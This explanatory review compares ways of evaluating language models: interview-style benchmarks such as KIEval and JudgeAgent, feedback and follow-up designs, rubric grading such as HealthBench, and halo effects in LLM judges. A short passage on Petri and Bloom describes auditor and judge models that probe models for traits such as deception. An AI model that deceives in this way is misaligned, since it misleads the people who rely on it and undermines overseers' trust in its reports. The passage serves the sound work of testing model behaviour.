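Yu and colleagues single out GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, which are 1.9 points apart on accuracy but 11.0 apart on KIEval. They suggest that benchmarks understate the differences between models by asking only for very short answers. MT-Bench also puts GPT-3.5 well ahead, but AlpacaEval puts Llama 2 70B ahead by 11 points, so tests with longer answers do not all agree.

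Much of the KIEval gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B comes from C-Eval, the Chinese dataset, where they scored 83.3 and 61.0. On the four English datasets the gap averages 8.3 points, though the models' average accuracies are almost identical. Yu and colleagues' point therefore still holds without the Chinese questions, but the gap is smaller.

On all five datasets, GPT-3.5's lead over Llama 2 70B was largest in conciseness. On MMLU, for example, it led by 21.4 points on conciseness, 6.5 on accuracy and 6.6 overall, so wordiness does not seem to have greatly lowered the overall score GPT-4 gave Llama 2 70B.

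The gap also depends heavily on the judge. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5 an overall lead of 11.4 points, while Claude 3 Opus gave it only 2.3. The two judges also disagreed about whether GPT-3.5's answers were noticeably more accurate. Claude gave the two candidates 98.6 and 98.3 for accuracy, and the only large difference in its marks was for conciseness, at 99.0 and 84.6. Claude's marks were so close to the maximum that they may have hidden real differences. Yu and colleagues attribute its higher marks to the way it handles system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

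The accuracy gap is sensitive to the test format. In *FreeEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 50.1% on HellaSwag in the cloze format and 30.6% in the letter format. A different format could easily erase or widen a lead of 1.9 points in average accuracy.

KIEval scores are more useful for comparing candidates on the same dataset than for comparing datasets, and they don't measure what percentage of a subject a model has mastered. All seven candidates had lower accuracy but higher KIEval scores on MMLU than on ARC-Challenge. GPT-3.5 answered 58.2% of the MMLU questions correctly but scored 96.2 in the interviews. One likely reason is that KIEval drops the seed questions GPT-4 gets wrong, which probably removes more of MMLU than of ARC-Challenge.

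### Newer models

The seven candidates are now several generations old, and there appear to be no published KIEval scores for newer models. FreeEval, a toolkit from the same research group, runs KIEval alongside other tests and saves every request and response, which makes old interviews easier to inspect. But the paper that introduced it in November 2024 reports no new KIEval scores.

Rerunning KIEval with the same seed questions would probably not distinguish today's leading models. GPT-3.5 already scored 97.6 on ARC-Easy, so a stronger candidate could gain at most 2.4 points. Harder seed questions would leave more room for scores to differ, but KIEval also needs a judge that can answer them. Yu and colleagues assume that the judge is more capable than the candidate, which cannot be true when the candidate is the strongest model available.

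Scores from other interview frameworks cannot fill the gap. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024), which describes one such framework, notes that differences in aims and methods make direct comparisons difficult. It still attempts a comparison, using 316 reasoning questions from MINT, an earlier multi-turn test. It compares the candidates' accuracy before any feedback or follow-up, and leaves the questions unchanged to keep the conditions similar. But it warns that differences in prompts and tool use could still make the two sets of results diverge.

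## Other interview designs: rewritten questions, feedback and adjusted difficulty

KIEval leaves the seed question unchanged, gives the candidate no help, and has no rule for how hard follow-up questions should be. Other frameworks rewrite the seed question, give hints after a wrong answer, or adjust the difficulty as the interview goes on. These changes let them measure things KIEval does not, but can make candidates harder to compare.

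### Rewriting the seed question

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, GPT-4o is both questioner and judge. It rewrites the seed question, gives feedback on wrong answers so that the candidate can try again, and then asks follow-up questions. Users can switch off any of these steps.

For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o replaces a number with an unknown or leaves out a detail. In one original problem, a two-pound cake needs 1.5 cups of flour, and the candidate must work out how many cups two five-pound cakes need. The rewritten version replaces 1.5 with *y*. Ten pounds of cake is five times the recipe, so the answer changes from 7.5 to 5*y*. Having memorised "7.5" doesn't help a candidate answer the new question, which should be easy for one that understands the proportion.

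DepthQA is a set of science and mathematics questions with long written answers. Here, GPT-4o instead writes a new question whose answer is in the same reference text. For example, a question about the properties of straight lines becomes one about parallel and perpendicular lines.

The rewriting happens before the interviews, and every candidate gets the same new questions. The table shows how six candidates did on 500 MATH problems. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the share of first-attempt failures that the candidate had solved by the third attempt.

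| Candidate | Original | Rewritten, 1st attempt | 2nd attempt | 3rd attempt | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.553 | 0.444 | 0.566 | 0.636 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.454 | 0.303 | 0.429 | 0.483 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.398 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.552 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.222 | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.236 | 0.346 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.222 | 0.348 | 29% |

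All six models scored lower on the rewritten problems at the first attempt. The researchers rewrote the questions mainly to counter contamination, but memorised answers are only one possible reason for the drop. Another is that the interview marks a model's working as well as its final answer. GPT-3.5 reached the right answer through faulty steps on 3% of the problems, which could explain up to 3 of the 8 points it lost.

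Some of the rewritten problems may also be harder or impossible to solve. The researchers prompt GPT-4o to remove information the solution depends on, and allow it to replace a number with "ambiguous words". This works for the cake problem because the answer becomes a formula. But if "How many whole numbers divide 60?" became "How many whole numbers divide *x*?", there would be no definite answer. The researchers checked 105 of GPT-4o's rewritten questions and accepted 89.5%, so about one in ten had some kind of problem.

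### What feedback measures

When the candidate gets a MATH problem wrong, GPT-4o compares the candidate's working with a reference solution and classifies the error as a missing concept, a misread question or a calculation slip. It then writes a hint that must not reveal the answer. Each new hint should be more specific than the last. In one example, the candidate had simplified a bracket wrongly, and GPT-4o told it to evaluate the power before subtracting.

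The score at the *n*-th attempt, or score@*n*, is the candidate's score after *n* − 1 rounds of feedback and revision, so score@1 is an ordinary test score. On MATH, only wrong answers lead to another attempt, so the score cannot fall. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.444 to 0.566 and then to 0.636.

A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model made a slip or doesn't know the method. A model that made a slip should be able to fix it after a small hint, while one that doesn't know the method will probably fail again. Feedback also tests whether a model can use a correction, which matters to anyone who works with it over several turns.

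The raw gain is a poor measure of this ability, because a candidate with a high first score has fewer failures left to fix. GPT-3.5 gained 0.264 and GPT-4o only 0.192. A fairer measure is the share of initial failures that the candidate fixed:

(score@3 − score@1) / (1 − score@1)

GPT-4o scored 35% by this measure and GPT-3.5 scored 29%, while Llama-3.1-70B did best with 40%. Llama started behind Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, but was well ahead by the third attempt. Qwen might still be the better choice for someone who can't check and correct a model's work and has to rely on its first answer.

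Part of the gain may come from another attempt rather than from the hint. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule that answer out, and a model whose output is partly random may succeed the second time anyway. Telling some candidates only that they were wrong could separate the two effects.

The hints were not always sound either. The researchers accepted 85.8% of the feedback they checked from GPT-4o, but only 58.1% from Llama-3.1-8B in the same role. GPT-4o sometimes criticised correct steps, repeated an earlier hint, or treated the reference solution as the only valid one. Such mistakes can make a candidate appear to learn more slowly than it does.

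### Follow-up questions

After the attempts, GPT-4o asks a follow-up question. If the candidate solved the MATH problem, it is asked to explain a step in its solution. If it failed, GPT-4o asks a question meant to find the source of the misunderstanding, such as what the Pythagorean theorem is.

GPT-4o answered 99% of the follow-up questions correctly after problems it had solved, and 17% after problems it had failed. GPT-3.5 answered 90% and 56% correctly. GPT-4o mostly fails on harder problems, so its follow-up questions after a failure are probably harder too, and the gap doesn't show that GPT-3.5 understands its failures better. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* therefore recommends using follow-ups to learn about a model's behaviour, not to rank models by accuracy.

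Writing follow-up questions during the interview avoids asking about something missing from the first reply, which can happen with fixed questions. When MT-Bench asked DeepSeek-Math for four headlines, the model replied with code for solving an equation. The fixed second question then asked it to change the second headline, which did not exist. Of MT-Bench's 80 second questions, 27 depend on the first reply. When GPT-4o wrote the second questions, 54 of 80 depended on the first reply for a strong candidate and 44 for a weak one, because GPT-4o changed the subject more often when the first reply was unusable.

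The researchers report that an interview of this kind costs about $0.07 at GPT-4 Turbo prices, compared with $0.135 for KIEval. They describe both figures as costs per evaluation round, but the KIEval figure matches the cost of a whole interview of up to five rounds.

### Adjusting the difficulty

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEAGENT*, argue that interviews like KIEval's stay too close to a single seed question and don't match their difficulty to the candidate. Their framework, JudgeAgent, starts with a short test of benchmark questions, then asks new questions on related material. GPT-4.1 writes the new questions and evaluates the candidate.

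JudgeAgent finds the related material through a graph that it builds from the benchmark's reference texts. GPT-4.1 marks the entities in each passage, such as "peritonitis" or "splenic rupture". Each entity becomes a node linked to the passages that mention it, and two entities are neighbours if they occur in the same passage or document. To write a question, JudgeAgent takes an entity from the seed questions, finds the closest match in the graph, and picks a passage about it. It then moves to a similar neighbour and picks another passage, repeating this for a set number of steps. GPT-4.1 writes a question and its answer from the collected passages.

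In one case, GLM4-Flash, a relatively weak free model, incorrectly answered a medical question about a closed abdominal injury with peritonitis. The graph linked this question to passages on splenic rupture and duodenal injury. GLM4-Flash then failed every question that combined duodenal injury with closed abdominal injury, which suggested a specific gap in its knowledge. A questioner that looked only at the original mistake gave much more general advice.

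New questions have one of three difficulty levels. An Easy question asks for a fact from the text, a Medium question tests understanding of a concept, and a Hard question requires reasoning in several steps. A correct answer earns 1 point at the Easy level, 1.5 at Medium and 2 at Hard, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Seed questions without a difficulty label count as Medium. After each round, JudgeAgent calculates the average points per question so far. The next question is Easy if this average is at most 0.5, Medium if it is higher but at most 1, and Hard if it is above 1.

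The experiments used batches of three seed questions and up to three further rounds. Here is an invented example with one new question per round:

| Stage | Result | Average so far | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seed questions | Two right | 3.0 / 3 = 1.00 | Medium |
| Round 1, Medium | Right | 4.5 / 4 = 1.13 | Hard |
| Round 2, Hard | Wrong | 4.5 / 5 = 0.90 | Medium |
| Round 3, Medium | Right | 6.0 / 6 = 1.00 | (end) |

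The rule adjusts slowly after a bad start. A candidate that misses all three seed questions and then answers everything correctly has averages of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50, so it never gets beyond Easy questions. Shi and colleagues intended some of this slowness, because they wanted moving up to get harder the longer a candidate stays at one level. But three rounds are too few to distinguish a candidate that was unlucky at the start from one that has only basic knowledge.

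The points are also a convention, which Shi and colleagues based on rules such as making one Easy and one Hard answer together worth two Medium ones. They did not measure how much harder the Hard questions are, and each question's difficulty depends on how well GPT-4.1 follows its instructions.

*MACEval* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by using tasks whose difficulty can be set directly, for example by changing the length of a string. The questioner raises the level until the candidate fails, while a separate supervisor model checks for repeated or unsuitable questions. Each level has ten questions, and the main score is the area under the curve of accuracy against difficulty. On one arithmetic task, GPT-4o reached level 2 and DeepSeek-R1 reached level 10. This method shows a model's limits more clearly than three broad levels do, but a question about abdominal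 injuries has no obvious equivalent of string length.

### Checking an interview by its advice

Shi and colleagues test JudgeAgent by checking whether its advice helps the candidate. After the interview, GPT-4.1 writes suggestions, and the candidate answers the seed questions again with those suggestions in its prompt. If accuracy rises, they conclude that the interview found real weaknesses.

GLM4-Flash started at 80.1% on the medical exam questions of MedQA. The researchers then removed parts of JudgeAgent to see how much each contributed:

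| Version of JudgeAgent | Accuracy after advice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.8% | 12.7 |
| Fixed difficulty rules | 89.7% | 9.6 |
| Random passages instead of the graph | 88.6% | 8.5 |
| No interview, only the seed questions | 86.5% | 6.4 |

Every part helped, and the versions ranked in the same order with GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 as candidates. But half of GLM4-Flash's gain remained without any interview. Adjusting the difficulty mattered much less for GPT-4.1, whose result fell by only half a point without it.

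The larger problem is that the adviser sees the correct answers. It receives the questions, the correct answers and the candidate's answers in its prompt, and must write suggestions that ensure the candidate "can answer correctly for the same questions". Shi and colleagues say the suggestions do not directly provide the answers, but a detailed hint can come close to doing so. When GPT-4.1 was both adviser and candidate, the advice raised the candidate's accuracy from 85.0% to 92.4%. Because both were the same model, much of the gain probably came from the answers and texts that only the adviser had seen.

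Shi and colleagues tried to rule out such leaks by giving each question only the advice written for other questions that shared an entity with it. GLM4-Flash still gained 7.1 points, compared with 9.1 from advice on the question itself. The advice therefore seems to contain knowledge that is useful beyond the question it was written for. But the gain does not show that the interview diagnosed the candidate correctly, because a good textbook chapter would also raise accuracy without any diagnosis.

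### Simulated users

In *IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the questioner needs help finding the answer, which reverses the usual situation. A language model plays a user with a multiple-choice question, such as why an electrical current travels faster through muscle than through fat. It asks the candidate for help one step at a time until it can choose an option, then rates the candidate's helpfulness and fluency from 1 to 5. The prompt can also give the simulated user a persona, such as an expert or someone who wants clear explanations.

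The candidate's result depends partly on which questions the simulated user can answer without help. People working with the old model text-babbage-001 chose the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4 in the user's role. GPT-4 could probably have answered many of the questions alone. It also rated text-babbage-001 at 2.30 for helpfulness, while people rated it at 3.84.

When GPT-4 acted as both user and judge, its ratings had an overall correlation of 0.61 with human ratings. When language models rated conversations that people had held, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42, although those tests used GPT-3.5 and Claude instead of GPT-4. This is unexpected, because agreement should be better when models and people judge the same conversations. The 0.61 correlation may mainly reflect the large differences in quality between the three old models in that test, which any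 judge would notice.

### A programming interview with a known solution

*Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, by Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, describes a test in which the questioner has a complete solution to each task. The test has 55 programming tasks, each divided into requirements that depend on one another. One task is to load a set of tweets, clean the text, turn it into vectors, train a classifier and save its accuracy. A requirement counts only if the program also meets the requirements it directly depends on, so a program that fails to load the tweets gets no credit for cleaning them.

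The questioner runs the program, compares it with the solution and gives hints, and the candidate submits a revised version. This can show whether a low score came from one early error or from many separate ones. If the candidate only failed to load the data, it may earn credit for several later steps after a single hint.

Unlike on MATH, a candidate's score can fall after feedback, because each revision may break something that worked before. With GPT-4.1-mini giving the hints, o4-mini went from meeting about 51% of the requirements to 59%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell from 55% to 46%. GPT-3.5 fell from 35% to 7%, partly because it often failed to write out the whole program again. Most candidates gained little when GPT-4o-mini gave the hints, so the result also depends on which model gives them.

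Experts rated 100 of GPT-4.1-mini's hints at 4.32 out of 5 on average. But a useful hint can give away too much. One named the function to call and the exact dataset and configuration to load, as in the reference solution. A candidate that succeeds after such a hint has shown that it can follow instructions, but not that it could have found the fix itself. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that the same hint may help some models more than others.

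### Behavioural audits

Some tests use the same three roles to examine how a model behaves instead of what it knows. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model starts from a short written instruction, plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge scores the conversation for traits such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 instructions, two auditors and three judges. Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, took over Petri's development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, the current version, Petri 3.0, also integrates Bloom, a tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with the judge's, finding a Spearman correlation of 0.86 for Claude Opus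 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agreement is close, but the sample is small, and the researchers had already refined the judge's prompt using mistakes these models made. Anthropic's announcements of Petri 2.0 and 3.0 include no such figure for Petri's judges.

### Whether two candidates take the same test

| Design | Source of the questions | Reference answer | What varies between candidates |
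|---|---|---|---|
| KIEval | Benchmark, then follow-ups written live | For the seed question only | Follow-up questions |
| *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* | Rewritten benchmark, then follow-ups written live | Yes | Hints and follow-up questions |
| JudgeAgent | Benchmark, then new questions from related texts | Yes, but GPT-4.1 writes the new ones | New questions and their difficulty |
| IQA-EVAL | A simulated user's requests for help | For the user's final choice | Requests for help |
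| Programming interview | Fixed tasks | Yes, a complete program | Hints |
| Petri and Bloom | Scenarios that a model acts out | No | The conversation, and in Bloom often the scenario |

Comparisons between candidates are easiest to interpret when only the help varies. In the programming interview, and in the MATH attempts before the follow-ups, every candidate works on the same problems and the judge applies the same standard. One candidate may get a better hint than another, but both must still produce a correct solution. The first attempt is the fairest basis for a ranking because no candidate has had any help yet.

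In KIEval and JudgeAgent, the questions also vary between candidates. If one candidate gets Hard questions and another gets Easy ones, their JudgeAgent scores are comparable only if the points reflect the real difference in difficulty. KIEval doesn't adjust its scores for difficulty. A researcher could check how much this matters by saving the questions from one candidate's interview and giving them to another, although some would make little sense without the replies that led to them.

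A reference answer helps the judge only if the answer is correct. JudgeAgent takes its new reference answers from GPT-4.1, the model that wrote the questions, so if GPT-4.1 misreads a passage, JudgeAgent may mark a correct reply as wrong. The reference solutions for the programming tasks met only 92.6% of the requirements according to the judge, partly because some datasets were no longer available and partly because the judge made mistakes.

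Audits have no correct answer to compare with, and their conversations can differ even between two runs on the same model. Gupta and colleagues deal with this by averaging over many conversations. For their main results, they generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and the rates mostly varied little between sets. Researchers who need exactly the same test for every model can set Bloom to use fixed prompts with a single reply, but the test is then no longer an interview.

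## Other ways of scoring several criteria, and whether the scores are separate

Several frameworks score a single answer on criteria such as accuracy and conciseness, just as KIEval scores a reply, but without an interview. They differ in how the judge sets a score and in how narrow each criterion is. They all work only if the judge can score one quality without the others affecting the score.

### Weighting marks by their probability

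Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced G-Eval in 2023 to score texts such as summaries. Each criterion has its own prompt, in which the evaluator describes the task and the criterion, for example coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge model turns this description into a list of steps, then follows them to score the text.

A judge that gives only whole marks tends to give the same mark to many texts of different quality. G-Eval gets a finer score from the probability of each possible mark. If the possible marks are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and *p*(*s*ᵢ) is the probability that the judge gives mark *s*ᵢ, the score is

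Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ) × *s*ᵢ

In this invented example, the most likely mark for both summaries is 4:

| | Probability of a 3 | Probability of a 4 | Probability of a 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 + 2.40 + 0.50 = 3.80 |
| Summary B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 + 2.40 + 1.75 = 4.30 |

GPT-4 did not output these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each mark 20 times and used the share of each answer as its probability. Summary A's probabilities would correspond to six 3s, twelve 4s and two 5s. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human marks for four criteria, GPT-4's scores had an average Spearman correlation of about 0.51 with the human marks.

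The formula makes scores more fine-grained but does not keep the criteria separate. A factual error can still lower the fluency score if it makes the judge less likely to give a high mark for fluency. The average also hides uncertainty, because a judge that assigns equal probability to 2 and 4 produces the same score as one that assigns all its probability to 3.

### Scoring named skills

FLASK (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses twelve narrower criteria, which it calls skills, including factuality, completeness, readability and conciseness. Each skill has its own rubric for marks from 1 to 5. The judge marks an answer only on the three skills that matter most for the question. It might mark a proof on logic, for example, but not on harmlessness.

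Three of the skills concern logic. Logical correctness is whether the final answer is right, logical robustness is whether the steps hold in general and avoid contradictions, and logical efficiency is whether the reasoning avoids redundant steps. The model in Advani's example whose two mistakes still led to the right answer for 15% of 80 should score high on logical correctness and low on logical robustness.

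KIEval separates accuracy from logic differently. Its accuracy criterion covers every statement in a reply, so the false steps in this calculation would lower the scores for both accuracy and logic, even though the final answer is right.

### Rubrics of yes-or-no items

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces broad criteria with many small ones. Each case is a conversation that ends with a user's message about health, and comes with a list of criteria that physicians wrote. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good reply should contain, and negative points if it describes an error or safety risk. An automated grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

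The score for a case is the sum of the points for all the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the highest possible number of positive points. In this invented case, a user asks which painkiller to give a father with sudden chest pain:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes |
| Asks which medicines the father takes | +5 | No |
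| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends a dose of a prescription painkiller | −8 | Yes |

The reply scores (10 + 3 − 8) / 18, or 0.28. Without the dangerous advice, it would have scored 13 / 18, or 0.72. Each criterion belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. A model's accuracy and communication scores therefore come from different criteria, whereas the KIEval judge's scores for accuracy and conciseness come from two broad questions about the same reply.

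*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 criteria from HealthBench to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The median was 12 criteria per summary. About 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid.

The study also checked the grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". F1 for "met" is high only if physicians agree with most of the grader's "met" verdicts and the grader finds most of the criteria that physicians consider met. A grader that always gives the more common verdict has a low macro-F1. For example, if physicians considered 80% of criteria met, always answering "met" would be right 80% of the time but would score only 0.44. On 3,000 responses with 6,200 physician grades, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709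 that HealthBench's developers had reported.

Newer graders are not clearly better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast, low-priced models on a sample from HealthBench. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority of physicians on 70.4% of the criteria, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%.

Physicians also disagree with one another about such items. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, with 1,022 criteria in total. Two physicians independently judged whether a model's replies met the criteria and agreed in 75.6% of cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.51). A yes-or-no question, though simpler than a mark from 1 to 4, can still require a judgment on which experts differ.

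The scores also depend on how well the criteria fit the setting. For example, a reply that correctly gives Japan's emergency number, 119, can lose credit if a translated criterion still requires a foreign number. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with a rubric they had only translated and with a version they had also adapted to the setting. The two rankings were similar (Kendall correlation 0.817), but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the same replies were graded again with no change to the rubric. Rankings can therefore stay similar even when many verdicts on single criteria are wrong.

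### How closely KIEval's criteria move together

Yu and colleagues published separate scores for each criterion for all 35 combinations of seven candidates and five datasets. The table, calculated from those scores, compares the other four criteria with accuracy:

| Criterion | Average distance from accuracy, in points | Largest distance | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1.0 | 3.3 | Above 0.99 |
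| Coherence | 6.2 | 13.1 | 0.99 |
| Conciseness | 8.6 | 24.5 | 0.77 |
| Relevance | 14.6 | 33.2 | 0.96 |

Accuracy and logic scores are almost the same. Relevance is always higher than accuracy, often by a lot, but the two rise and fall together. A candidate's relevance score therefore adds little information about its rank beyond its accuracy score.

Conciseness is the exception. On ARC-Easy, MPT 7B scored 63.9 for accuracy and 81.8 for conciseness, while Llama 2 70B scored 90.3 and 79.6. A judge that simply turned one overall impression into five marks could not have given the less accurate model a slightly higher score for conciseness.

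The overlap between accuracy and logic has two plausible explanations. The first is that the two qualities go together in the replies. A candidate that doesn't understand heat conduction is likely to make false statements about it and draw bad conclusions from them. The second is that the criteria overlap in meaning, since a conclusion that depends on a false statement is not well supported.

The other explanation is a halo effect, in which a general impression, or an impression of one quality, affects the marks for other qualities. Psychologists have documented this in human ratings since 1920. A judge that notices a factual error might also lower the mark for logic, even if the conclusion follows from the premises.

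Other evidence, including Advani's results on ARC, shows that right answers and sound reasoning don't always occur together. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), one of two scores based on the written reasoning had a correlation of −0.083 with the correctness of the answer. That figure comes from 28 data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Four other scores in the study were correlated partly because their calculations all used the same extracted answer.

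These findings don't show that KIEval's accuracy and logic marks should differ widely. They come from comparing reasoning with the final answer, whereas KIEval's accuracy mark also covers the statements that make up the reasoning, so a correct answer with false steps should get low marks for both accuracy and logic.

The published scores can't show whether the judge separated the criteria, because each one is an average over 200 interviews. If half the replies got a 4 for accuracy and a 2 for logic, and the other half got the reverse, both averages would be 3 even though the judge had scored the two criteria differently in every reply. The scores for individual replies would show this.

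The human ratings don't show whether the judge's scores are separate either, because KIEval's three raters gave each reply a single overall mark and didn't mark logic or any other criterion on its own. Those overall marks had a correlation of 0.761 with the judge's accuracy marks and 0.768 with its logic marks, so both criteria track what people think of a reply overall.

### Experiments that change one quality at a time

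Researchers can separate the two explanations by damaging only one quality of a text and asking the judge to score another. If that score falls, the judge must be the cause, because the quality being scored hasn't changed.

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to make 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases. Each kind of edit was aimed at one quality. For example, one original summary says that Josh wants a tablet and that Brian considers other brands better than Apple. An edited version says that Brian considers Apple the best brand, which contradicts the source conversation, but the grammar is still correct. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect.

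The judge marked one criterion at a time. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average marks fell after four of the edits:

| Edit | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | No contradiction | No unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Adds unsupported details | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| Has spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
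| Changes the order of sentences | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

When a text contradicted its source, its grammar score fell three quarters as much as its contradiction score, even though the grammar was sound. This is strong evidence that the judge itself can create overlap between criteria.

But the confusion varies with the type of error. Adding unsupported details mostly affected the score that Hu and colleagues meant it to affect. Reordering sentences hardly changed any score, even the one for coherence, which should have fallen. A judge can therefore be too sensitive to one flaw and miss another.

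GPT-4, which marked a fifth of the texts, was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the marks that should fall but worse at leaving the other marks unchanged, especially after contradictions and grammatical errors. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for judging, did worst at both.

KIEval's judge was also a version of GPT-4, and the flaw that most affected scores on other criteria in this experiment, a contradiction of known facts, resembles a false statement in an interview. Some of the overlap between KIEval's accuracy and logic scores therefore probably comes from the judge. The experiment can't show how much, because it didn't test logic and its judge could compare each text with a source, which KIEval's judge usually can't.

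*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a halo effect produced without damaging the text. A language model assessed business models, and the researchers added a sentence naming a supporter of the business. Naming a famous investor or entrepreneur changed the results by 12 to 13 percentage points, although the business model was the same. The researchers also tried an unknown person's name to check that the fame mattered and not just the endorsement.

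### Why instructions and definitions help so little

Hu and colleagues told the judge to score only the given criterion, much as KIEval's prompt does, but this brought only slight, unreliable improvements. They also tried having the judge list specific problems before scoring, check whether its first assessment had kept to the criterion, or read the definitions of other criteria. Some of these methods helped a little, but none produced large improvements in all cases.

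Longer definitions did not solve the problem either. GPT-3.5 gave similar marks whether the prompt fully defined fluency or only named it. Marks for different criteria did become more alike as the definitions became shorter, so detail helps somewhat. But even with no criterion in the prompt, the judge reacted strongly to contradictions and bad grammar. Hu and colleagues concluded that these reactions are probably the model's default way of evaluating a text.

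KIEval's prompt clearly distinguishes accuracy from logic, but that doesn't guarantee that GPT-4 scores them separately. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of model judges, describes this as a problem of discriminant validity, the requirement that a score not track qualities it isn't supposed to measure. It also reports that judges often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

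### When earlier marks influence later ones

Asking for all the marks in one response can create a further problem, because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. After giving a low mark for accuracy, it may give a low mark for logic partly because of the first mark.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) tested this on SummEval by having the judge give four marks in one response. Marks were much higher on average when the previous mark was above 5 than when it was exactly 5. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a good summary is often good in several ways, but the effect was large enough to make the marks less accurate. Moving coherence to different places in the order also changed its marks, depending on which criteria came before it.

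KIEval's judge gives all its marks in one response, with logic directly after accuracy, so it has already written any comment about a factual error when it scores logic. Changing the order of the criteria, for example by putting conciseness between accuracy and logic, would be a simple test of how much this affects the logic score. Yu and colleagues did not report such a test.

The order of scoring can't explain all of the confusion between criteria. Hu and colleagues' judges marked each criterion separately, so no earlier mark could influence them, yet a contradiction still lowered the mark for grammar.

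### How much of the overlap comes from the judge

A high correlation between two criteria may come from a halo effect, or from good writers often doing well on both. Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate these causes in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve models used five criteria to mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. A statistical model then predicted each mark from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty.

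The difference between the actual mark and the prediction is what these factors don't explain. Suppose an essay's predicted mark is 120 points for both grammar and argument, but the judge gives it 160 for each. If a judge's marks often differ from the predictions in the same direction on several criteria, a shared impression is a likely reason. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between these differences.

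The correlations between the judges' original marks ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. After the adjustment, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with an average of 0.26. Much of the overlap on these essays seems to reflect real differences in quality, but the statistical model can't explain all of it. The adjustment may remove some halo along with the real differences, or leave some of those differences behind.

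People also show this halo effect. Sunkavalli compared the models with two trained raters on two sets of English essays. The models' median halo was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison between different sets of essays had suggested that the models were worse than people or about the same. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the human figures also depended heavily on how they were calculated.

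Human raters may also have a halo effect, letting one impression affect several scores, so a judge can agree closely with them without scoring each criterion separately. Edited texts provide a clearer test because the researchers know which quality they changed.

### Whether separate calls help

The obvious remedy is to ask the judge about each criterion in a separate call, so that it can't see its other marks. Sunkavalli tested this with six low-priced models. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. The test was a follow-up outside the study's original plan, but it compared the two methods on the same essays.

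*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) also used a separate prompt for each criterion. Its five judges marked documents on three criteria for clarity and three for usefulness, and the correlations between criteria within each group ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. The marking guide was also quite specific. For example, on one criterion, a document missing one of the six required sections got a 3 out of 5. The study did not test marking all the criteria in one call, so it is unclear whether the separate prompts or the specific guide kept the correlations low. Low correlations are also not always a good sign, since random marks would be uncorrelated too.

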